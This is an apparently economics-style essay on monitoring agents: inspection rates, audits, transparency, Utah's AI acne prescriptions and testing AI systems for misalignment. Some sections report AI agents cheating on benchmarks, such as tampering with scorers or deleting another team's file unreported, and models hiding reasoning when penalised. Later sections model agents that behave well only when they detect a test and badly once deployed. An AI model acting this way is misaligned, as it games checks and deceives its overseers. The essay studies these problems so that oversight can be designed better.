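In Prat's model, the principal always gains from seeing results. *Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) showed that this depends on the two possible mistakes being equally harmful. An expert whose results are visible has more reason to choose the action most likely to be right. If one mistake does much more harm than the other, the principal may prefer an action that is less likely to be right.

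Suppose most of a surgeon's patients don't need an operation. If the hospital sees only whether the surgeon operates, a surgeon who wants to look able will tend not to, since an able surgeon would usually find that no operation is needed. Now suppose that, on the surgeon's evidence, one patient has a 60 percent chance of needing the operation. If the hospital will find out whether the surgeon was right, operating is better for the surgeon's reputation. But if a needless operation does 100 units of harm and a missed one does 50, the expected harm is 40 from operating and 30 from waiting. The hospital would want surgery only if the chance that the patient needs it were above 67 percent, so for this patient a surgeon who conforms by waiting serves the hospital better than one who tries to be right.

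Fox and Van Weelden also found that when one state of the world is much more likely in advance, the principal should never observe both the action and the result. If seeing the result helps, the principal does even better by not seeing the action. Prat's inequality has a similar implication, because its right side grows as p approaches 1, making disclosure harder to justify. Complete transparency is therefore a poor choice for experts on rare events, such as engineers looking for faults in dams that are nearly always sound, if those experts care mainly about their reputations.

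All of this assumes that experts do not know how good they are. Prat reports that experts with some knowledge of their ability conform less, but still conform. Other economists have modelled experts who know their ability well and found the opposite distortion, in which an expert with poor evidence takes a surprising position to look confident. A principal can therefore predict from theory that experts will act less honestly when their actions are visible, but not whether they will conform or take surprising positions.

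### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

In October 1993 members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, learned that a nearly verbatim record of their meetings existed. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes. Members believed that no other record remained once the minutes were out, but staff had kept typed transcripts when they recorded over the tapes. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed the archive under pressure from Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Federal Reserve's secrecy, and the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

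Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used this surprise to test two predictions. Publicity should make members prepare more, because outsiders can see who has done the work, and it should also make them conform. The study covered the 19 members serving when the news broke, from four years before it to four years after.

Comparing the two periods is not enough, because the economy changed between them and so did what members had to discuss. The Federal Reserve also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared less experienced committee members with veterans in the same meetings, which cancels out anything that affected all members equally. Newcomers have more reputation to gain or lose because outsiders know less about them. If newcomers went from citing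 10 figures a meeting to 16, for instance, while veterans went from 10 to 12, Hansen and colleagues would attribute the difference of 4 to newcomers' concern for their careers.

The simplest measures were counts of words, statements, questions and numbers. The researchers measured content with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each speech belongs to each group. It sorted the committee's language into 40 topics, such as inflation, trade and commodity prices. The researchers kept the topics that best predicted whether a member would disagree with Greenspan about interest rates. They identified these disagreements from an economist's earlier reading of the transcripts for spoken dissent.

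They used these topics to measure conformity in several ways. One measure was how many topics a member covered and how evenly. Another was the overlap between a member's topics and the committee's average. For each topic, they multiplied the member's share of attention by the committee's share and took the square root, then added the results. A member whose shares match the committee's scores 1, and a member with no topics in common with it scores 0. A third measure was the likelihood that a member was not voicing dissent, estimated from the member's choice of topics.

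They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members described the state of the economy, after weeks to prepare. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded. Better preparation should appear mainly in the first part, and conformity in the second, where members had just heard a powerful person's view.

Both effects appeared. After 1993, newcomers increased their use of numbers more than veterans did, and covered a wider range of topics when discussing the economy. When discussing policy, they spoke less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Across the whole committee, meetings became more scripted, with less back-and-forth.

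To weigh the gain from better preparation against the loss from conformity, Hansen and colleagues scored each member's influence with a method similar to the one Google used to rank web pages. Members score highly if colleagues, especially influential ones, go on to discuss the topics they raised. Newcomers' influence rose after 1993, particularly over Greenspan. The researchers conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity, and probably more.

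That is good evidence that newcomers brought more useful material to meetings, but weaker evidence that the committee made better decisions. A newcomer can set the agenda with well-prepared figures while keeping quiet about a doubt that would have changed the vote. The score also measures which topics colleagues took up, not whether interest rates suited the economy.

The Federal Reserve's case differs from that of Prat's fund manager in two ways that favour disclosure. First, members can prepare more or less thoroughly, whereas the manager in Prat's model receives evidence without effort, so publicity cannot make him work harder. Second, the transcripts come out after five years, when outsiders can compare what a member said with what happened in the economy. According to the theory, seeing both the action and its result is safer than seeing the action alone. Broadcasting the meetings live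 might produce more conformity than Hansen and colleagues found.

### Results that agents can game

A principal that watches only results avoids the fund manager's kind of conformity, but it needs those results to capture what it wants. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied an agent that divides its effort among several tasks, some of which the principal can measure better than others. In one of their examples, paying teachers for test scores encourages them to drill the tested skills, possibly at the expense of students' curiosity and clear expression, which the test does not measure.

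Suppose an agent will work ten hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it divides them between two tasks, only one of which the principal can measure. The value of the work is the hours spent on the first task multiplied by the hours spent on the second, so five hours on each produces a value of 25. If the principal starts paying even a little for the measured task, the agent spends all ten hours on it, which doubles the measured result but reduces the value of the work to zero.

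An agent that likes doing a balanced job would shift fewer hours. A small bonus might move it to a 7/3 split, which yields 21, and a larger one to 9/1, which yields 9. The harm also depends on how the tasks combine to produce value. If the value were the sum of the hours instead of the product, every split would yield 10 and the bonus would do no harm.

Holmström and Milgrom's result for an agent that does not mind risk is simple when the principal cannot measure the second task at all. The best bonus for one more unit of the counted task is

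b = B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ is the value of that unit, B₂ is the value of a unit of the uncounted task, and k is how many units of the uncounted task the agent gives up. In the example, at a 5/5 split, another hour of either task is worth 5 and each displaces an hour of the other, so the best bonus is 5 − 1 × 5, or zero. If an extra counted hour displaced only half an uncounted one, the formula would give a bonus of 2.5. For an agent that dislikes risk, noise in the measure brings the best bonus closer to zero.

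Tying pay to the count hurts this principal, but merely having the count does not, because the principal can ignore it and keep the fixed wage. Many principals, however, cannot ignore a count once it exists. If a school board publishes test scores, parents and politicians may reward high scores whether or not the board wants them to.

The principal could also split the work between two agents, hiring each for five hours and paying one by the count and the other a fixed wage, and still get 25. Or, if it could observe how a single agent spent its hours, it could ask for five on each task without having to measure what the second task produced.

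An agent who neglects uncounted tasks may still leave the count accurate, but an agent can also falsify the count. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for teachers doing this in Chicago's public schools. To detect altered answers, they looked for classes with both large test-score gains that disappeared the next year and improbable answer patterns, such as the same run of answers from many pupils. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year, and that it responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

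When Chicago later retested selected classes under closer supervision, those suspected of cheating because of unusual answer patterns lost much of their gains. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns largely kept theirs. A principal that looked only at average scores would have praised both groups of teachers. The answer sheets made it possible to tell the groups apart because they contained evidence of how the scores were produced.

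AI agents also cheat on tasks, at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, covers cheating by 20 models. It reports the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. This share was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent.

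According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, which had to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. Measured by free space, the job succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5's estimated cheating rate is 4.1 percent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. With that much uncertainty, small differences between the best models mean little, but it could not explain the gap between rates of 0.8 and 62.8 percent.

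How much a principal can learn from a good result depends on these cheating rates. Suppose every attempt that involves cheating passes, as do half of honest attempts. Then 77 percent of passes would come from cheating at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, and fewer than 2 percent at Astra's. These figures are not forecasts, since real work may offer fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios, but a principal that gives a pass from either agent the same weight will badly misjudge one of them.

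To find this kind of cheating, evaluators examine more than the score. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor that reads all of a model's reasoning and actions and marks the steps that break the rules. The institute checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified, and treats the rates of cheating it reports as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Reading the reasoning also carries a risk. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model for bad thoughts can teach it to hide them.

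### Choosing what to watch

A principal should watch actions if it can recognise proper conduct and the results are slow, incomplete or easy to fake. The village knows how deep the stone should be, so it should measure the stone while the contractor is laying it instead of waiting to see how long the road lasts. Such actions reveal little about whether the agent is clever, so watching them gives the agent no reason to try to look clever. The factory can likewise compare the price of each order its purchasing agent prepares with the market price before the order goes out.

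Principals do better to watch results than actions if they hired the agent for judgement they lack. An investor who could tell from a list of shares whether the manager had chosen well would hardly need the manager. For watching results to work, the results must arrive soon enough to matter, cover most of what the principal values and be hard for the agent to alter. If one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, the principal should also decide in advance how strong the evidence for the risky action must be. The hospital, for example, could require a 67 percent chance that the patient needs surgery. Without such a standard, an expert who wants to be right will take the risky action too often.

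Observing both results and actions makes sense when the agent could fake the results and the principal can check for cheating without evaluating the agent's judgement. An investor can have an accountant confirm that the shares exist without seeing which shares they are. If the principal needs to see the agent's decisions, it can wait until the results are in, as readers of the Federal Reserve's meeting transcripts do. The case for observing both is strong for an AI agent that writes software, because passing tests are easy to fake and a record of the agent's actions is easy to keep. The fund manager's problem would arise only if the agent changed its choices to look competent to whoever reads the record. The principal can test for that by comparing runs in which the agent expects a reader with runs in which it doesn't.

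Sometimes a principal should act on neither results nor actions. If results reflect only part of the job, and watching the work would push the agent into conventional choices or stifle the initiative it was hired for, a fixed wage may be the best contract. The agent in the ten-hour example produced 25 for a fixed wage, but it was willing to work the ten hours and had no reason to favour either task. A principal that pays a fixed wage must therefore choose its agents carefully, and it needs some other protection if one bad decision by an agent could ruin the principal.

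## How often to inspect

A factory can compare the price of every order with the market price at almost no cost, but most checks cost more. An engineer has to travel to the village and dig into the road, and a physician has to read the patient's file. A principal that cannot afford to check everything must choose what share of the work to check, and the agent will usually have some idea how large that share is.

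### The rate that deters

Suppose a violation gains the agent 10, and the agent pays a penalty of 40 if an inspection catches it. If the principal inspects a random share q of the work and an inspection never misses a violation, the agent expects each violation to cost it 40q. Violating pays only while 40q is below 10, so inspecting just over 25 percent of the work is enough to deter the agent. In general, the rate must satisfy

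q > gain / penalty

With a penalty of 400, an inspection rate just over 2.5 percent would be enough. By this reasoning, a principal can inspect less often by threatening heavier penalties.

The formula applies to the chance of a penalty, which can be much lower than the chance of an inspection. If the principal can prove only half of the violations in the work it inspects, it must inspect more than 50 percent of the work. If it can prove only one in five, the agent faces a 20 percent chance of a penalty even when the principal inspects everything, and still gains by violating.

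### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce violations

This calculation treats the inspection rate as fixed, like the chance of rain, but the rate can depend on how people behave. Police, for example, have less reason to patrol a road on which nobody speeds. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy.

To include the principal's choice, suppose each inspection costs the principal 2 and a violation does 10 of damage, which the principal recovers if it catches the violation. If the agent never violates, inspecting wastes 2, so the principal stops. The agent then starts violating, which makes inspection worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which both sides act unpredictably, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing its behaviour. The principal is indifferent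 between inspecting and not inspecting when the agent violates 20 percent of the time, because 20 percent of 10 is 2. The agent is indifferent between violating and complying when the principal inspects 25 percent of the time.

Doubling the penalty to 80 halves the inspection rate and leaves violations at 20 percent. At first the agent violates less, but the principal then finds fewer violations and cuts back its inspections until violating pays again. The principal is no better off, because what it saves on inspections it loses on violations that it no longer catches. A principal that could bind itself to an inspection rate would do much better:

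| Penalty | Principal can commit | Inspections | Violations | Principal's cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | No | 25% | 20% | 2.00 |
| 80 | No | 12.5% | 20% | 2.00 |
| 40 | Yes | Just over 25% | None | 0.50 |
| 80 | Yes | Just over 12.5% | None | 0.25 |

When the principal cannot commit to an inspection rate, the violation rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the value of catching a violation. It does not depend on anything about the agent. Tsebelis showed that rewarding good conduct therefore does not reduce violations. If the principal paid the agent 5 for every job without a violation, inspections would fall to 12.5 percent and violations would stay at 20 percent. A stronger temptation does not change the violation rate either, as *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) notes. If a violation gained the agent 20 instead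 of 10, the principal would inspect half the work and the agent would still violate 20 percent of the time.

Tsebelis concluded that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the inspector's incentives instead of the agent's. Halving the cost of an inspection, or doubling what catching a violation is worth to the inspector, would cut violations to 10 percent. Heavier penalties allow an organisation to inspect its staff less often, though Tsebelis noted that they may also make staff more anxious.

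### Objections to the result

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, replied that the result fails if the policy-maker moves first. Tsebelis had argued that the result holds even then, because a police force that deterred all speeding would want to cut its patrols. But a force that has committed to a patrol rate cannot cut it, and the table shows that the force gains from this commitment.

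They also found that the result holds only for small enough changes in payoffs, even when both sides move at once. If the penalty in the example were 8, the agent would gain from violating even if inspection were certain, and so would always violate. Raising the penalty from 8 to 40 would cut violations from 100 to 20 percent. Their last condition is that the players choose from a short list of options, such as violating or not, whereas a driver can choose any speed and a contractor can skimp by one centimetre or by seven.

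Tsebelis relied on indirect evidence, a 1978 review in which the criminologist Daniel Nagin found no solid proof that penalties deter crime. That finding fits the theory, but it is also consistent with penalties deterring crime and the data being poor. Places with more crime may adopt harsher penalties, which would hide a deterrent effect in any comparison between places.

### Making the inspection rate believable

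A principal that announces a 26 percent inspection rate will be tempted to skip inspections once the agent behaves. It can remove the temptation by giving the decision to someone who does not bear the cost. For example, it could hire an outside inspector under a contract that pays for each completed inspection, whether or not it finds anything. It could also have software select the jobs at random and send the list to both sides, so the agent would notice a skipped inspection.

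The agent has to be able to see the commitment. According to *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), the advantage of moving first disappears if the other side observes the move with even slight noise. An agent convinced that the principal has settled on 26 percent will attribute any sign of a lower rate to chance and go on behaving well. But the principal can then quietly inspect less, so the agent has no good reason to be convinced. The result applies less directly to long relationships, in which an agent can learn the rate from how often it is inspected.

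Commitment also reduces flexibility. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, studied an enforcer that can either commit to a strategy first or stay free to react, when enforcement can still repair the harm. A principal that has promised to spread its inspections evenly cannot move them to jobs that look suspicious. One solution is to promise a minimum share of random inspections and pay for extra ones when something looks suspicious.

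### Audits that villages knew were coming

The Indonesian audits that cut missing spending from 27.7 to 19.2 percent were a commitment of this kind. Olken studied 608 villages in East and Central Java where elected village teams were about to build roads, without outside contractors, at an average cost of almost $9,000. After the villages had received their funding but before building began, Olken told 283 of them that they were certain to be audited; the usual chance was 4 percent. A computer had randomly selected subdistricts rather than individual villages, because news of auditors in one village might have made its neighbours fear an audit too.

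A letter from the audit agency confirmed the announcement about two months later. Early in construction, auditors visited one village in each of the chosen subdistricts, mainly to prove that the threat was real.

The engineers who estimated what each road had actually cost shared no information with the auditors. They dug ten 40-centimetre-square holes at random points on each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand blows off trucks without any theft, so Olken had four short test roads built from known quantities of material to see how much the engineers would fail to find. The estimated level of theft depends on this correction for normal losses, so it is less certain than the difference between audited and unaudited villages.

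That difference was about 8 percentage points, or 30 percent of what went missing when audits were not certain. Olken's estimates range from 4.8 to 9.1 points depending on the statistical method and which spending is counted, and the smallest could be due to chance. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards, when the engineers had already taken their measurements. Theft therefore fell because of the prospect of an audit, not because of anything the auditors corrected.

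Much theft remained even when villages were certain to be audited, partly because an audit did not guarantee punishment. The auditors reported problems in 90 percent of villages, but most were skipped procedures or missing paperwork, which could not prove theft. Village officials rarely faced prosecution, and were more likely to face embarrassment when the auditors read their findings to a village meeting, or defeat at the next election. In audited villages whose head faced an election within two years, Olken's estimate of missing spending falls to about 6 percent. This suggests that a heavier penalty reduces violations when the inspection rate is fixed, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen would expect. This evidence is weaker than the main result because Olken did not assign election dates at random.

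Officials may have shifted some of their gains to hiring, since the auditors did not check who had worked on the road. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it in audited villages than in other villages. Officials under scrutiny may instead have wanted workers they could trust, but villagers with many social ties, who might have been equally trustworthy, were not clearly more likely to get paid work in audited villages.

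Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. In some villages, helpers handed out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings at which the building team accounted for its spending. Attendance rose by about 15 people, or 40 percent, but total missing spending fell by no more than 3 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 points, while theft of materials hardly changed. Olken's explanation is that a worker who complains about unpaid wages may get the money, whereas a villager who complains about thin gravel shares the benefit with everyone who uses the road.

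The comment forms reduced theft when schools handed them out, but not when neighbourhood heads did. The heads' forms came back with more favourable comments, even though more money was missing in those villages, which suggests that the heads had given them to their friends.

An audit cost $335 per village, plus about $31 of villagers' time, and reduced theft by $468. Olken suspected that auditing half or a quarter of villages might achieve most of this reduction at much lower cost. That would be true if the fear of an audit rose quickly at low audit rates and then levelled off. If it rose in proportion to the audit rate, halving the audits would halve the benefit. The experiment compared only audit rates of 4 percent and 100 percent, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

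### Who responds to the audit rate

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues varied the monitoring rate among employees of a call centre business. They were testing the "rational cheater model", in which employees anticipate the consequences of cheating and cheat whenever the gain exceeds the cost. A significant fraction of the employees behaved this way, cheating more when monitoring fell, but a substantial proportion did not respond. Whether employees responded was related to how well they thought the employer treated them in general.

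According to Olken, the experiment also showed strongly diminishing returns to monitoring. A mixed workforce could produce that pattern. Suppose that out of 100 employees, 60 never cheat, 30 cheat only if the chance of a penalty is below 10 percent, and 10 cheat only if it is below 40 percent. Raising the chance from 5 to 15 percent stops 30 people cheating. Raising it from 15 to 35 percent requires twice as many extra inspections and stops nobody. A single formula for the deterrent rate would not capture this, because gains and penalties differ between employees and some employees would never cheat.

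A principal with many agents can therefore learn more by trying several inspection rates than by calculating one. It should measure violations separately from the inspections it is varying, as Olken's engineers did. Otherwise, a higher inspection rate will uncover more violations and make conduct appear worse even when it has improved.

### Random or scheduled inspections

A 25 percent inspection rate could mean a visit every fourth week or a one-in-four chance of a visit each week. If violations leave no trace after the week in which they happen, an agent that knows the schedule will comply every fourth week and violate in the other three. A random 26 percent chance each week would deter the same agent completely, at almost the same cost. Surprise matters less for a road, because a layer of stone that was laid too thin stays that way, so an audit on a known date after construction can catch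 skimping from any week.

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose effort gradually changes the quality of its product, and whose reputation depends on what inspections reveal. If inspections happen on fixed dates, the firm has the least reason to make an effort just after one, when the next is furthest away. Inspections that are equally likely at every moment keep the firm's incentive steady, so they are best when the principal mainly wants to motivate it.

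Periodic reviews are best when the principal mainly wants to know how good the firm is. The principal learns little from a review that closely follows another, and much more when the last one is out of date. Random inspections are badly spaced for this purpose. If the chance of inspection is one in four each week, a quarter of inspections come a week after the previous one, and one gap in ten lasts more than eight weeks.

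If an agent does not react to the prospect of inspection, the principal has no reason to make inspections a surprise. For example, if an AI system makes the same mistakes whether or not a check is due, the principal can check on a regular timetable. The principal should still choose the cases at random, because a sample of easy cases would make the system look better than it is.

### A schedule that loosens with experience

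In October 2026 Utah began letting software from Nolla Health, a New York company, prescribe acne creams and gels without a doctor's visit. Oversight depends on how many patients the software has treated. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, the software prescribes on its own and a physician reviews the prescriptions afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports a weekly sample, whereas HealthDay reports a monthly check of at least 10 percent of prescriptions.

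A physician can stop bad prescriptions during the first stage, but can only correct them after that. The delay in correcting them is easier to accept for creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, than it would be for stronger drugs.

Suppose the physicians find no errors. If the software's true error rate is p, its chance of getting n prescriptions right in a row is

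(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, roughly 3 divided by n. After 100 prescriptions without an error the limit is about 3 percent, and after 500 it is about 0.6 percent. A single error in the first 100 would raise the limit to about 4.7 percent. The first stage alone is a fairly weak test, because software that got one prescription in a hundred wrong would still have a 37 percent chance of passing it without an error.

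A clean overall record can also hide a problem with one medicine. Nolla's software chooses among eight medicines. If one accounted for 50 of the first 500 prescriptions, the limit for that medicine would be almost 6 percent. In an earlier Utah pilot, in which software renews existing prescriptions, physicians had to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If they found no errors, the limit for each class would be about 1.2 percent.

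These limits assume that physicians recognise every error. If they missed three in ten, the limit after 500 prescriptions with no errors found would be about 0.85 percent instead of 0.6. The limits also assume that later prescriptions resemble the earlier ones. Nolla might update its software, or the app might attract patients with different skin problems. Some agents also behave differently when they know someone is watching. The state could deal with software changes by restarting the count after each major update.

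Testing before launch helps less than the number of test cases suggests. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tried the software on more than 10,000 cases (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). If the software made no errors in that many cases, the upper limit on its error rate would be 0.03 percent, but only for patients who resemble the test cases and photograph their faces equally well.

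Once physicians check only a sample, their chance of noticing a change depends on how many prescriptions they read, not on the percentage. Suppose the error rate rises to 3 percent. If the software treats 1,000 patients a month, a 10 percent sample contains 100 prescriptions and has a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. If it treats 100 patients a month, the sample contains only 10 and will usually include no errors. Physicians would need about ten months of a year-long pilot to reach the same 95 percent chance. A minimum number of checks would protect patients better than a minimum percentage. Checking weekly would also shorten the time a new fault could go unnoticed.

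A 10 percent sample is also a weak deterrent for anyone who might gain from careless prescribing, since the penalty would have to exceed ten times the gain. In addition to sampling, Utah requires the company to report any harm to a patient within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. Under this rule, the state will learn about a bad reaction sooner than about a cream that doesn't work.

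### Dividing review along a chain of AI systems

The physicians' corrections make it harder to decide when to loosen the checks. In the first stage, patients get only prescriptions that a physician has approved, so how their skin responds depends on both the software and the physician. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. If an AI system is right 67 percent of the time and a reviewer corrects 70 percent of its errors, the final work is right 90 percent of the time. A principal that judged the system by the final work would trust it far too much. Azevedo proposes recording how often the system was right before correction and using that rate to decide how much freedom to give it. Utah collects a similar figure, according to Cybernews, which reports that Nolla must disclose how often its software and the reviewing physicians agree.

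Azevedo also calculates the smallest share of work that a reviewer must check to reach a required quality:

share = (required quality − uncorrected quality) / (error rate × share of errors the reviewer corrects)

If the system is right 55 percent of the time, the reviewer corrects 65 percent of the errors in the work they check, and the principal needs 80 percent of the work to be right, the reviewer must check at least 85 percent of it. This is much more than the 25 percent that deterred the agent in the inspection game. Unlike correction, deterrence also improves the work that nobody inspects. Review does not change how often Azevedo's systems make errors, so the principal can improve their work only by correcting it or using a better system.

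Many AI systems now work in chains, in which one model writes code, another evaluates it and a third decides whether to release it. Azevedo recommends correcting the earliest steps first because errors there carry through to later steps, but Azevedo's equations do not always support this. Suppose each of two steps is right 80 percent of the time when its input is right, and a reviewer who corrects 70 percent of errors has time to check only one step. The final result is right 75 percent of the time if the reviewer checks the first step and 89 percent if the reviewer checks the second, where they can also correct errors inherited from the first.

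Early review works better when several later steps depend on the same source. If the first step feeds three separate second steps, reviewing it makes all three results right 75 percent of the time, while reviewing only one of the second steps gives an average of 72 percent. A principal should therefore put its reviewer at the source when many later steps share it, and at the end of a simple chain unless errors become harder to recognise or undo as the work moves along.

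Azevedo also estimates how long such a system can run before someone has to intervene:

time = (best achievable quality − required quality − loss from complexity) / rate of decline

In Azevedo's simulations, each additional yes-or-no decision that the system makes during its work lowers quality by about 2 percentage points. Suppose a system can reach 90 percent, the principal requires 80, and the work involves two such decisions. That leaves a margin of 6 points, which lasts six weeks on average if quality declines by 1 point a week as conditions change. The next full check should come sooner than that. In Azevedo's model, a few systems last much longer than average, so more than half fall below the required quality within six weeks.

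## Finding out how the agent behaves when unwatched

The agent in the inspection game gains 10 from a violation and loses 40 if an inspection catches it, so inspecting 26 percent of its work is enough to deter it. The principal learns nothing from these inspections about what kind of agent it has, because an honest agent and a merely cautious one both produce a clean record. If the principal starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that its agent would violate whenever violating paid, its estimate should still be 30 percent after ten clean jobs. At an inspection rate of 24 percent, an agent of that kind would violate every time, and the principal would have a 94 percent chance of catching it within ten jobs. A clean record would then lower the estimate to about 3 percent, but the agent might commit ten violations while the principal was finding out.

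A principal needs to know how the agent behaves when unwatched if it plans to inspect less later, or to give the agent work the principal cannot inspect. If it will always inspect a quarter of the work, it can do without this knowledge.

### Tests that a bad agent chooses to pass

*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies this conflict for an agent on probation. At every moment the principal can hire the agent, fire it or pay to keep testing it. A good agent always works hard, while a bad one can either slack or put in the effort to imitate a good one. The principal can look for two kinds of conclusive evidence: a pass, such as an outstanding piece of work, which only an agent that works hard can produce, and a fail, such as proof of misconduct, which only an agent that slacks can produce. A pass leads to hiring and a fail to firing.

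The agent sees how strong the test is before deciding whether to imitate. A bad agent will go on slacking only if

p × (H − V) + q × (V − F) ≤ c

Here p is the rate at which hard work produces passes, and q is the rate at which slacking produces fails. H is what being hired is worth to the bad agent, F is what being fired is worth, V is the value of its present position, and c is the cost of imitating the good agent. The left side is what the bad agent would gain from imitation through more passes and fewer fails. If this exceeds c, the bad agent imitates the good one, both get the same results, and the principal learns nothing from the test. The agent's incentives therefore limit how much the principal can test.

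Suppose being hired is worth 100 to the bad agent, being fired is worth −100, and imitation lowers its payoff by 20 a month. An agent close to being fired might value its position at −80. It has only 20 more to lose, so the principal can run a test that exposes a slacker once a month on average. But it would gain 180 from a pass, so a test designed to produce passes can do so only about once in nine months. For an agent close to being hired, whose position is worth 80, a test can expose a slacker about once in nine months or produce a pass about once a month.

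The principal therefore does best to look only for fails when it is inclined to fire the agent, and only for passes when it is inclined to hire. If a fail-only test goes on without a fail, the agent's prospects improve and it has more to lose, so the principal has to weaken the test. Eventually the principal looks for both kinds of evidence at the same low rate, once in ten months in this example, until it finds one. Cetemen and Dilmé show that this kind of probation classifies every agent correctly in the end. Good agents wait longer under fail-only tests, and bad agents wait longer under pass-only tests.

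Probation may cost more than it is worth. If a good hire gains the principal 100 and a bad one loses it 100, then by their formula, probation is worthwhile only if it costs less than 5 a month. Otherwise the principal should hire or fire at once and accept some mistakes.

A principal that could commit to a testing policy would keep the test constant. Under one such policy, it would look only for passes and never fire anyone. In the example, a good agent would then pass at a rate of 0.2 a month, waiting five months on average, while a bad one would stay on probation for ever. After two years without a pass, a principal that began with even odds would put the chance that the agent is good below 1 percent, yet it would have to keep paying for the test. Under the other policy, the principal would look for fails as intensively as possible but still wait for a pass before hiring, even once it was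 almost certain that the agent was good. Cetemen and Dilmé point out that a manager with discretion over hiring may not stick to either policy.

All of this depends on the bad agent losing something when it imitates a good one. As that loss, c, falls to zero, so does the budget, and the principal can learn nothing from any test the agent recognises. A piece of software may lose very little by behaving well during a test. The principal can increase the loss by leaving the agent unsure whether it is being tested, because an agent that behaves well may then be giving up a real opportunity.

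### When doubt about being tested deters

Suppose an agent gains 1 from misconduct when nobody is testing it and loses 9 when somebody is. As with inspections, a high enough chance of being caught deters misconduct. The agent behaves whenever it thinks the chance of a test is 10 percent or more. If it thinks the chance is only 1 percent, it expects to gain 0.90 from misconduct, so the possibility of a test no longer deters it.

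A small flaw in the tests can cause such a drop. Suppose one job in ten is a test, and some detail appears in every real job but in only one test in eleven. An agent that notices the detail lowers its estimate of the chance that the job is a test from 10 percent to 1 percent. To bring the estimate back to 10 percent without fixing the flaw, the principal would have to raise the share of tests to 55 percent of all jobs.

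The principal can still learn from the flawed tests. An agent that misbehaves whenever it notices the detail will misbehave in one test in eleven, so the principal has about a 95 percent chance of catching it in 32 tests.

### An agent that cannot remember its tests

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen model this kind of doubt in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (2024). An AI system faces several tests and then, if the principal deploys it, one real job. Each time, it chooses between a good act and a bad one. An aligned system wants what the principal wants, while a misaligned one prefers the bad act only in the real job. If a misaligned system can tell the tests from the real job, it behaves well in every test and badly once deployed, so testing is worthless.

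In the model, the principal erases the system's memory after each test and makes the tests look like the real job. The system knows the rules but not where it is in the sequence, so it has to choose the good act with the same probability, γ, every time. Suppose a misaligned system gains R from a bad act in the real job, loses 1 from a good act there, and gets nothing if the principal never deploys it. If the principal deploys only systems that pass all N tests, the misaligned system's expected payoff is

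γᴺ × [(1 − γ) × R − γ]

which is highest at γ = [N / (N + 1)] × [R / (R + 1)]. With R equal to 1 and a single test, the system chooses the good act 25 percent of the time, so the principal catches it in three cases out of four. With three tests it chooses the good act 37.5 percent of the time and passes all three only about 5 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues call this screening.

They also found that a principal can sometimes do better by deploying a misaligned system and disciplining it than by screening it out. Suppose R is 9, and a good act is worth 1 to the principal and a bad act -1. A misaligned system would then be willing to act well up to 90 percent of the time in return for being deployed. The principal can run many tests and deploy any system that acts well in almost 90 percent of them. A misaligned system cannot act well only in the tests, so it also acts well almost 90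 percent of the time in the real job. If half of all systems are misaligned, perfect screening gives the principal an average of 0.5, while this policy gives it nearly 0.9.

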